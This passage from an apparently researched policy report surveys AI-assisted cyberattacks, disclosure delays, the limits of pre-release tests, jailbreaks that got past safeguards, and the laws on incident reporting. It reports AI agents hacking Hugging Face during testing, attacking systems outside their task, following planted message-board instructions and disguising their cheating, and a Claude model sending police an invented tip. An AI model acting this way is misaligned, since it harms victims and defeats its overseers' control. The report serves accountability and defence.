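Other researchers have found attackers in the same way. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses requests that hackers typed into Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex. The hackers had accidentally exposed records of these requests online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Bot Mutiny notes that an attacker who targeted South Korean banks also left Claude Code histories in open folders.

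Sometimes the evidence is indirect. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied two campaigns in Latin America and found a chat interface for AI models on one attacker's server. It inferred much of the AI use from file names and repeated, slightly altered scripts. These clues are reasonable evidence that a model helped, but they may not reveal which one, in which case nobody knows which developer to warn. Palo Alto Networks shared its findings with other security companies, but its published account doesn't mention contacting any AI developer.

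An attack that uses several models is harder for any one developer to recognise. The Information's *Hackers Used Claude and Grok to Fully Automate Attacks on Banks*, from October 2026, describes a group called CyberCartel that attacked more than 400 Latin American financial targets (this counts targets, not successful break-ins). The group used AI agents running on models from Anthropic, SpaceX and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, among others. Each developer could at most see the part of the operation that used its own model, while the cybersecurity startup that investigated the group could look at all of it.

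Security teams sometimes find an attack before it does much harm. In May 2026 Google's Threat Intelligence Group disrupted a criminal group that had used AI to find and exploit a zero-day vulnerability in a popular administration tool, according to the OECD's *Google Thwarts First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit Attempt* (2026). The group had planned to use the exploit on a large scale.

Searching open servers is a good way to find attackers, but it mostly finds careless ones. Unit 42 observes that the attackers it studied used AI to solve technical problems and then failed to secure their own server. Careless groups can still do harm. Geller (2026) reports in *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* that the two less sophisticated groups CrowdStrike studied still hacked into "numerous organizations". But a disciplined spy agency that runs an open-weight model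 on its own closed servers would probably escape both this kind of search and the developer's monitoring. The public record therefore likely overstates how amateurish attackers who use AI are.

### Victims, governments and journalists

Victims often can't report misuse of a model because they can't tell that the attacker used one. In the Mexican case, some supposed victims didn't even agree that there had been a break-in. The national electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access in recent months, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had breached its systems. They may have missed the intrusion, or Gambit may have been wrong about some of the targets, since an attacker's files record only what the attacker believed.

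Even a victim that responds quickly may not be able to tell that the attacker was an AI system. In May 2026 the software registry RubyGems removed more than 500 malicious packages and suspended new registrations for four days. Researchers linked the packages to OpenAI agents, according to the AI Incident Database, but RubyGems couldn't confirm that AI had written them. OpenAI confirmed that the platform had been in use but had not verified the claims about malicious uploads. Even if the researchers are right, the incident would count as misuse only if a customer was running the agents.

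Governments receive information from developers and security firms, but none of the main misuse cases here first became public through a government announcement. In December 2025, Mexican officials said they were investigating breaches at several public institutions. Bloomberg couldn't establish whether those were the same breaches, and the officials' brief statement would not have helped Anthropic or OpenAI find the accounts. Governments may well have passed on other cases privately.

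Security firms did the technical work in the Mexican, CrowdStrike and CyberCartel cases, and journalists publicised the findings. Journalists also asked the developers for comment, which is how the public got Anthropic's and OpenAI's statements on the Mexican theft. But a reporter can't make a company answer, and a security firm's discovery may get little attention if no large publication covers it.

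### The wider record

By 17 November 2026, *AI Hacking Incidents* listed 289 reported attacks since the start of 2023. It graded 146 as confirmed, meaning that the developer, the victim, a government or the main investigator had said, with evidence, that the attacker used AI. In another 110 cases, a credible security firm or agency had inferred AI use from clues such as the style of the code. The other 33 were only suspected.

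| Year | Reported attacks | Attacks in which AI reportedly did some of the attack work |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

The dramatic growth is in published reports, which the dataset's compilers warn "show what got noticed and written up". Security firms now look for AI in attacks, and journalists want to write about it, so reports could increase faster than attacks. MIT gives a similar warning about its own incident data, which depends on voluntary reports. The dataset also includes scams that use cloned voices and faked video calls, not just computer break-ins.

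The share of reports in which AI did some of the attack work rose from 16% in 2025 to 45% in 2026. The increase is probably at least partly real, because models became much better at hacking in those years and greater attention to AI wouldn't necessarily change this share by itself. But publishers may prefer stories about autonomous attacks to ones about criminals who used a chatbot to improve their emails.

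The dataset also shows how hard it is to check a reported case or hold a developer accountable for it. Only 57 of the 289 cases were reported by two or more independent publishers, and another 201 were reported by just one. Reports name the model in 119 cases, or 41%. In the rest, the public can't ask the developer when it learned of the misuse, because no one has publicly identified the developer.

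### How long disclosure took

The table gives the disclosure lag for five cases. The last column shows what the developer has said about when it found out.

| Case | Activity began | First public account | Disclosure lag | When the developer knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion of at least 17 organisations | Summer 2025, exact date not stated | Anthropic, August 2025 | About 1 month, possibly more | Before publication, date not stated |
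| Suspected Chinese espionage | By mid-September 2025 | Anthropic, 13 November 2025 | At least 2 months | Mid-September 2025 |
| Mexican government data | December 2025 | Gambit Security, 24 February 2026 | About 2 months | No date in either company's statement |
| French-speaking activist | By spring 2026 | Anthropic, September 2026 | At least 3 to 6 months | Before publication, date not stated |
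| CrowdStrike's four groups | May 2026 | CrowdStrike and WIRED, 21 October 2026 | About 5 months | No comment before publication |

Outsiders weren't consistently faster than Anthropic. CrowdStrike published about five months after the attacks began. Like an AI company, a security firm can hold back a discovery until it has a polished report. Gambit was much quicker, publishing its first post within about two weeks of the end of the Mexican campaign.

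Readers can only roughly estimate how long after responding to its September cases Anthropic published them. *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns* (Riley, 2026) covered the report on 10 September. The delay would be at least eight months for an operation that Anthropic stopped in December, but less than six weeks for one it stopped in August.

The same disclosure lag can result from very different failures. A developer that takes three months to notice an attack and publishes the next day needs better monitoring. If it instead notices on the first day but waits three months to publish, its monitoring is fine, but other possible victims are warned late. For most of the cases in the table, nobody outside the company can tell which happened.

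### Reasons for delay, and reasons to doubt them

Investigations take time because an attacker may have many accounts, and banning the first one immediately can warn the attacker before investigators find the others. In one of Anthropic's influence cases, a single person in Bangladesh used 29 accounts. Early findings can also be wrong or incomplete. Bloomberg's first story on the Mexican theft described roughly a month of activity, but Gambit's technical report of 10 April put it at two and a half months. The number of attackers is also uncertain. Live Science describes a small group, while Check Point's *AI attacks are no longer experimental* describes a single operator.

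But Gambit's example also shows that a company can publish early and correct the details later. Gambit published a first account in February and a fuller one about six weeks after that. A developer could likewise announce, for instance, that it had stopped an attack on hospitals and was still counting the victims, though it would have to accept some embarrassing corrections.

Notifying victims is another good reason to wait, because a public account might lead other criminals to a weakness that the victim hasn't fixed. Anthropic allowed three days for this after its test incidents in July 2026, but notifying victims of misuse can take more time. One attacker in its September report took data from thousands of organisations that were customers of a single software supplier, and contacting all of them would take far longer than that. Once a developer has notified the victims, this reason no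 longer applies.

Police may ask a developer to keep quiet about misuse so that suspects don't flee or destroy evidence. This is a plausible reason for a delay, but outsiders can't check it. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with the authorities where appropriate, but its account of the hacking cases doesn't mention any request to delay publication. A developer could say in its report that it had waited at the authorities' request, without naming the suspect or the agency.

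Publishing cases in batches is a weaker reason for delay. A report with many cases helps readers see patterns and takes less work than writing up each case separately. But the publishing schedule probably explains much of the delay for the oldest cases in Anthropic's September report, because the operations ended at different times over about nine months, and the investigations, notifications and police inquiries are unlikely to have all finished together. Microsoft had already published an account in July of how the Russian espionage group attacked people through hotel Wi-Fi, so at least that part of the case didn't need to stay secret until September.

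Developers can reduce the harm from a late report by warning people privately. Anthropic says it shared intelligence on its cases with industry partners and authorities where appropriate, which may have protected many organisations months before the public report. A large bank that buys threat intelligence would probably benefit, but a small clinic outside these networks might have to wait for the public report. The disclosure lag therefore overstates the delay only for well-connected defenders.

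A developer also has a commercial interest in delaying disclosure, since news that criminals used its model may worry customers and regulators. These cases don't prove that Anthropic or OpenAI delayed for that reason. But a developer usually decides when to publish a report that would embarrass it, so vaguely citing an ongoing investigation shouldn't be enough to justify several months of silence.

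People affected by an incident can be less tolerant of delay than the company is. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about a homicide during a test. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny. The usual reasons for waiting were weaker than in most misuse cases because there was no outside criminal to catch.

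Developers could settle much of this argument by publishing four dates for each case: when the activity started, when they noticed it, when they banned the accounts, and when they notified the victims. These dates would rarely help an attacker once the operation was over, and they would make comparisons between developers fairer. At the moment, critics can measure the delay when a developer searches for misuse and reports it, but a developer that doesn't search appears to have no delay until somebody else finds a case.

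## Why does misuse occur despite testing before release?

Anthropic tests its models for hacking ability before release, but criminals and spies have still used them in attacks. This can happen even when the tests are accurate, because they measure what a model can do, while misuse also depends on who gets the model, what software they connect it to and whether the safeguards stop them.

### Ability and risk

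*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that a risk assessment has to cover operational factors and the likely impact of an attack as well as the model's technical ability. An attacker has to choose a victim, pay for computing time, avoid arrest and turn stolen data into money, and hacking tasks test none of these steps. The AI Security Institute also calls evaluations "an imperfect measure of AI's real-world impact".

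Some of the best evidence that more capable models are not always riskier comes from tests on fraud. AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* describes more than 20,000 test runs on 14 models. AISI imitated the long conversations a criminal might have with a model about romance scams, identity theft or impersonating a chief executive, and marked the replies using criteria developed with law-enforcement experts. Larger and newer models were no more helpful to the criminal. Only "uncensored" open-weight models, which had been retrained to stop refusing requests, gave substantially more help.

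Even so, 88.5% of all replies scored low on whether a fraudster could use them directly. The study, *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026), concludes that the current risks from text-generating models are fairly small, but it didn't cover cloned voices or faked video, which many scams now use.

A model's ability matters more in hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the Zero Energy range with its cyber safeguards off and never succeeded, so removing safeguards isn't enough when the target is hard. But many real targets are much easier, and models far less capable than the best can help attack them.

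### Misuse below the thresholds

Companies write their safety frameworks for severe or extreme harm, as the Frontier Model Forum explains. A model can therefore help with a lot of ordinary crime without crossing the frameworks' thresholds.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches 13,873 observed actions to MITRE ATT&CK, the public catalogue of attackers' methods. About two thirds of the accounts, 560, had used Claude to write malware. Only 54, or 6.5%, had used it to move through a network after breaking in, which is a large part of what a cyber range tests. Writing malware is mostly programming, so a developer can hardly sell honest customers a model that programs well without making the same skill available to attackers.

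Anthropic banned other accounts in the same period, but the study includes only those with enough detail to analyse, so they aren't a random sample. About 80% of the attackers used Claude Code, a programming tool, which may partly explain why so many of them wrote software.

The attackers also became more dangerous during the year, at least by Anthropic's own measure. Guru and colleagues scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding marks for the threat the attacker posed, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. They added the marks instead of multiplying them so that an attacker with working malware would still score substantially even if nobody had found a victim yet. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of this rise. The score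 also measures how worrying a case is, not whether the attack would have worked.

Attackers also seem able to do a lot with models of ordinary ability. In the hacking cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report, they used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which Anthropic sells to the general public. The only case in the report that involved Fable or a Mythos-class model was one of illicit distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train another model.

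Anthropic says its safeguards greatly reduce the help Mythos can give with harmful hacking. That may well be part of the explanation, but so is timing. The public couldn't use a model of this class until June, and allowing for the export restriction, attackers had access for about nine weeks of the period the report covers.

Some of the misuse was more advanced. The Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates had Claude search around the clock for flaws in security products. One of the group's automated processes produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, and the group's own laboratory tests confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major product. Anthropic's threshold in January 2026 listed discovering new zero-day exploits as an example of dangerous ability. Either these models were closer to the threshold than their general release suggested, or the group's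 own software supplied much of the ability they lacked.

### Attackers' own software

Attackers also build their own software around a model after its release, so the system they use isn't the one the developer tested.

The suspected Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 is the best-documented example. It got the maximum score of 100 in Guru and colleagues' study, although the attackers used only 30 of the catalogued techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more. Unlike those accounts, the attackers had connected Claude Code to standard security-testing tools and let it carry out successive stages of the attack with little human involvement. Anthropic reported in September that this method had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Much of the necessary software is now free to download.

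Such a system can also correct its own failures. The Russian espionage group in the September report had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malware and rebuild the malware until it went undetected. Astra scored 52% on Irregular's evasion tasks, but a group that can check the result and try again needs only one success. A test without this kind of feedback could easily underestimate what a patient attacker would achieve.

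This kind of software makes an attacker's skill a poor predictor of how dangerous they are. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. A beginner who downloads a good framework may now resemble the expert in many developers' threat models more than the beginner.

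Before release, evaluators can't test a model with tools that nobody has written yet. They can repeat their tests after release with the tools attackers are using by then, which would be more informative than reusing the original ones.

### Do the safeguards hold?

Evaluators usually measure hacking ability with some or all of a model's safeguards off, so the results can't show whether the safeguards would stop a criminal. The safeguards have to be tested separately, and the published results of those tests are not very reassuring.

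The AI Security Institute had expert testers attack the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that they found a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safeguards. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test, and it also worked when the model was acting as an agent over many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version was better.

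Most criminals are less skilled than the institute's testers, but once one person finds a universal jailbreak, others can copy it. GPT-5.5 was not unusual. In December 2025 the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that safeguards were improving, but that the institute had found a way around them in every system it tested.

Repeated attempts make the problem worse. If a safeguard stops 99% of malicious requests and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting through at least once. A developer can ban the account long before the hundredth attempt, so monitoring can matter as much as the quality of refusals. An attacker with multiple stolen API keys can keep trying for longer.

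OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that accounts for repeated attempts. An attacking model converses with Astra, adjusts its approach after each reply and makes a set number of attempts. Astra passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of them. OpenAI also tested Astra on a fixed set of hostile requests, half of them written by an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used in training. This is a sensible precaution because a model could otherwise do well just by learning to recognise one attacker's style.

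Astra did better than earlier OpenAI models on both tests. The tests cover the model alone, without the filters that OpenAI adds for customers, so the complete product should be harder to misuse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company can make Astra refuse more for users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. This depends on flagging the right people, which is difficult when attackers and defenders ask for the same things.

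### Hugging Face's investigators

After the break-in of July 2026, Hugging Face's staff needed to work out what the intruder had done from a record of more than 17,000 events. They first gave the record to commercial models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The requests contained large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked them because, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

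Hugging Face's staff switched to GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, and ran it on the company's own machines. It helped them finish an analysis in hours that would normally take days, without sending the stolen credentials in the record outside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and check such a model before they need it. This is good advice for a company with powerful hardware and staff who can use it, but a small clinic is unlikely to have either.

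Hugging Face noted that the attacker had no such restrictions, and thought it was using either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one. In fact, OpenAI itself had reduced the safeguards to test its models' full ability. The attacker therefore had a less restricted version of an American commercial model than Hugging Face could get.

The case quickly became political. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, wrote that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security" and that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones would do. The victim of the attack had found Fable's safeguards too strict, but about five weeks earlier the government had found them too weak. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reports that the administration imposed its June export restriction on Fable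 and Mythos after hearing of a jailbreak that got past Fable's cyber safeguards.

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, concluded that defenders need open models, which let them work "without asking anyone's permission". His business depends on such models, and he has long opposed restricting them. His company was more cautious in its disclosure, saying the episode is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

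Some errors of this kind are unavoidable. Suppose that 100 in every 100,000 security requests are malicious, and that a filter catches 95% of those while wrongly blocking 2% of the rest. It would block 95 malicious requests and 1,998 legitimate ones, so about 95% of the blocked requests would be legitimate. These figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever honest users greatly outnumber attackers. Loosening the filter to help honest users would let more attackers through.

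Better models can reduce both errors. OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and also refuses fewer harmless ones, although this result covers safety topics in general, not just hacking. Even a better model can't detect an intention that the request doesn't reveal.

Developers have therefore started to consider who is making a request. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets approved defenders continue with riskier security work, and OpenAI has a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which Hugging Face has since joined. These schemes would have helped Hugging Face in July only if it had signed up beforehand, and a victim who has just discovered a break-in can't wait for approval. A fast emergency route for victims would be worth having, though attackers would try to use it too.

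### Open-weight models

Testing safeguards is of limited use for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove the safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that once a developer releases such a model, it permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users or fix weaknesses. In AISI's tests, the safeguards on recent open-weight models were hardly an obstacle.

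AISI found that the best open-weight models of mid-2026 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 on short hacking tasks, but only Opus 4.5 from November 2025 on the longer cyber ranges. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. The estimate also can't show how long open models will take to match Mythos Preview, which was a much larger advance than earlier models had been.

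Open-weight models can also be cheap to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro was weaker on the ranges, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

Given these advantages, it is a little surprising that so much of the recorded misuse involves Claude. One reason is probably that Claude is better at the work. Another is that Anthropic monitors its users and publishes what it finds, whereas nobody can publish a study of 832 banned GLM-5.2 users. The record can't show how much misuse has already moved to models without a provider.

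Even if a company tested and guarded its closed model perfectly, it could only delay some attackers, because they might have an open-weight model with similar abilities about six months later.

### What incidents can teach the next tests

The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to update their threat models using incident reports, and a few companies have described changes they made after particular incidents, mostly to safeguards. Anthropic used the study of banned accounts to extend its automated detection to the methods that high-scoring attackers favoured, and it is developing ways to detect attacks that a model carries out largely by itself. It also says it strengthened its safeguards after every case in the September report. It understandably gives few details, so outsiders can't tell whether the changes worked.

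Changes to threat models are harder to find. The nearest example is Anthropic's discussion with MITRE about extending MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques. Every action in the study fitted an existing category, but the catalogue has no entry for an AI system that links the stages of an attack and decides what to do next. An evaluator who used the catalogue to plan tests could include every technique the Chinese spies used and still not test for this ability, which made their campaign unusual.

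The break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during testing, led to the best-documented new test. OpenAI took some of the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the test its agents had been working on, and hid a second answer in the software that ran them. A model could get that answer only by attacking systems outside its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, made a substantial attempt to do so in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting. Astra never made a substantial attempt, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs.

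OpenAI built another test around the improvised message board that its agents had used. It gave a model an ordinary browsing task and access to a simulated board full of improper instructions. Sol used the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%, while Astra used it in 27% and never followed the instructions. Both tests measure what a model does without being asked, so they would be little help against a criminal who asks for an attack.

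Misuse cases could improve tests in a similar way. OpenAI already checks that jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing no longer work on Astra. A developer could also give a new model the requests that attackers made from banned accounts, and measure how far the attackers would get with the safeguards on. It would have to vary the requests, since attackers wouldn't repeat them exactly. The developer already has the records, and could publish the success rate without revealing the requests.

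Such a test would still be biased towards attackers who got caught, and a model that passes a test based on the last incident can still fail in a slightly different situation. OpenAI warns that its result for Astra covers only two planted targets and doesn't show that the model would respect every boundary. That warning was justified, because on 28 September, less than four weeks after OpenAI published the result, the AI Security Institute reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These attacks target software that other organisations rely on. The institute's own agents had tried something similar against a real open-source project in July, so the institute may well have got the idea for the test from that incident.

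## What do laws require before release and after an incident?

As of December 2026, the European Union and California have rules in force for developers of the most capable models. New York's rules take effect on 1 January 2027, and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect the same year, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). No US federal statute requires AI developers to test their models or report incidents, but the federal government has intervened in other ways.

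### Testing and publishing before release

Of these rules, only the EU's directly require testing. The AI Act requires providers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", including through adversarial testing. It presumes such a risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), written by independent experts, gives the details. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it lets companies show that they comply with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the Code's safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

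A developer that signs the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before placing it on the market. The report covers the model's characteristics, the risk assessment and the measures taken to reduce the risks, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to demand access to models, and its evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). A team that size could examine a few models thoroughly, but probably not every major release.

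The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, their capability thresholds, use of outside assessors and handling of risks from internal use. The law doesn't require any particular test, but when these companies release a model, they must publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far third-party evaluators were involved. They can include all of this in a system card.

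California's law therefore mostly enforces commitments that companies write themselves. A company must follow its framework, but can weaken it as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The rule on timing is more useful. Developers must publish the summaries before the model or with it. Google's system card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came out three weeks late in 2025, which would now break the law if the model was above the computing threshold. The rule also applies when a developer gives a model only to selected customers, so it covers programmes like Project Glasswing. Lending a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation doesn't count as a release.

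The summaries don't have to include the number of attempts, the budget or whether the safeguards were on. But SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable ones made in good faith. A company that published only the low score its model got with safeguards on might break that rule, depending on what a court considered misleading.

SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This requirement partly addresses METR's objection that testing at release comes too late, though the public doesn't see the summaries.

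The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes nearly the same publication duties and also requires registration. From January, large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names, offices, major owners and contacts, but no test results. New York opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

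### Reporting after an incident

California and New York both require developers to report a "critical safety incident", which they define as any of the following:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
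- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or another serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight".

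These definitions leave out a lot. Under the first category, a developer wouldn't have to report the theft of the weights of the world's most capable model until it led to someone's death or injury. A billion-dollar attack might also fall outside the definition if a criminal closely directed the model, because a person was in charge. The laws cover one of the Frontier Model Forum's two main worries, attacks without human intervention, but largely ignore the other, help for unskilled attackers.

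| Rules | Status in December 2026 | What developers must report | To whom and how fast | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force; AI Office can enforce since August 2026 | A serious incident, such as serious harm to health, property or the environment, a violation of fundamental rights, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure; the Code also lists serious cybersecurity breaches | AI Office, "without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 days for a cybersecurity breach, up to 15 days for other harm | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
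| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovery; a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | A critical safety incident, defined as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours; the same 24-hour rule | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
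| United States, federal | No statute specific to AI developers | Nothing | Not applicable | None |

According to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), New York's 72-hour deadline starts once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a developer can't gain time by putting off a formal conclusion. European fines can be much larger than American ones. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million. The two states can fine only large developers, and New York's law doesn't let victims sue under it, as Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026) shows.

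The EU also asks for a much fuller report than California does. In California, a developer gives the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories of the EU Code must report the chain of events, the people affected, the corrective actions and a root cause analysis. They then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They must also look for incidents in press reports, research papers and public databases, which makes it harder to avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them.

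The EU rules are less clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the Code leaves the criteria open. The question came up in September, when a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the malicious packages in the RubyGems software registry, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026). The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI. The Commission does not consider filing a report an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A company unsure whether to report should therefore have little to lose by doing so, provided the Commission keeps to that view in practice.

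These rules do not guarantee that the public will hear about an incident. Both state laws exempt the reports from public-records requests, and the states will publish only anonymised, combined information once a year. California's first such report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's is due a year later. Neither law requires the developer to tell the victim, though data-breach laws may. A company could therefore meet every deadline and still take many months to disclose an incident.

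Employees could reveal some cases. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage these risks if they report a serious concern to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. Outside evaluators such as METR aren't on that list, so an employee who reported a concern to one couldn't clearly rely on this protection.

### A misuse case and a test incident

California's SB 53 came into force during the theft of Mexican government data, which ran from December 2025 to February 2026. Anthropic almost certainly had no duty to report the theft under that law, because nobody has linked it to a death or injury or shown damage close to $1 billion, and a person was directing Claude. New York's law, had it been in force, would almost certainly not have required a report either.

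It is unclear whether the EU rules required Anthropic to report the theft. Anthropic has signed the Code, and ALLAI points out that a developer has to report even if it only reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm. The theft looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which Anthropic would have to report within five days. But the known victims were in Mexico, and it isn't clear how far the EU rules cover harm there. Anthropic also hasn't said when it learned of the theft, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had met the deadline.

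The test incident is the break-in at Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, conclude that OpenAI arguably didn't have to report it under the state laws. The first three categories require actual harm on a scale that didn't occur, which leaves deception. Arnold and Llerena divide this category into three conditions:

- *The model deceived its developer.* This was arguable in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.
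- *It did so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour.* This was probably true. The test was meant to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company.
- *The incident showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.* This is the hardest condition to meet, because the financial damage was limited and nobody was hurt.

The outside investigators later found that agents had tried to disguise their cheating, which makes the first condition easier to meet. The third condition is still doubtful, so the incident was probably not reportable in California, though a regulator could reasonably disagree. If it was reportable, OpenAI had until about 4 August to report it, 15 days after it found the stolen credentials. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly two weeks before that deadline.

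Lawyers disagree about the EU rules as well. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, is less sure that OpenAI had to file its report. The difficulty is probably that the Act's duties concern models on the EU market, but companies often run these tests on models they haven't released. In this case, OpenAI was testing both GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released that month, and an unreleased model.

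The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about their test incidents after judging the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The requests cover security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. If the Act doesn't cover tests on unreleased models, the strictest of these laws would not cover the type of incident that dominated the summer of 2026.

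### The federal position in the United States

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that asked for a voluntary framework for testing the hacking ability of advanced models before release. The government would get access to a model up to 30 days before its release, and the order explicitly creates no licensing requirement. By early August the White House had finished the framework and was discussing next steps, according to Stanciuc (2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). In November, The Information reported that the administration would not give out details (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). The public therefore can't judge how good the tests are or know what happens if a model does badly.

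The government had already shown that it could act without a company's agreement. On 12 June, ten days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, according to Smart AI Trends' *Anthropic Mythos Recall* (2026). Anthropic shut off both models completely, presumably because it could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. Masnick and Gellis (2026) report that the government acted after Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, tipped it off about a jailbreak.

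*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a Lawfare analysis from October, argues that all this amounts to licensing in practice. A company that declines a voluntary test now knows that the Commerce Department can take its product off the market. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, although no law required it to.

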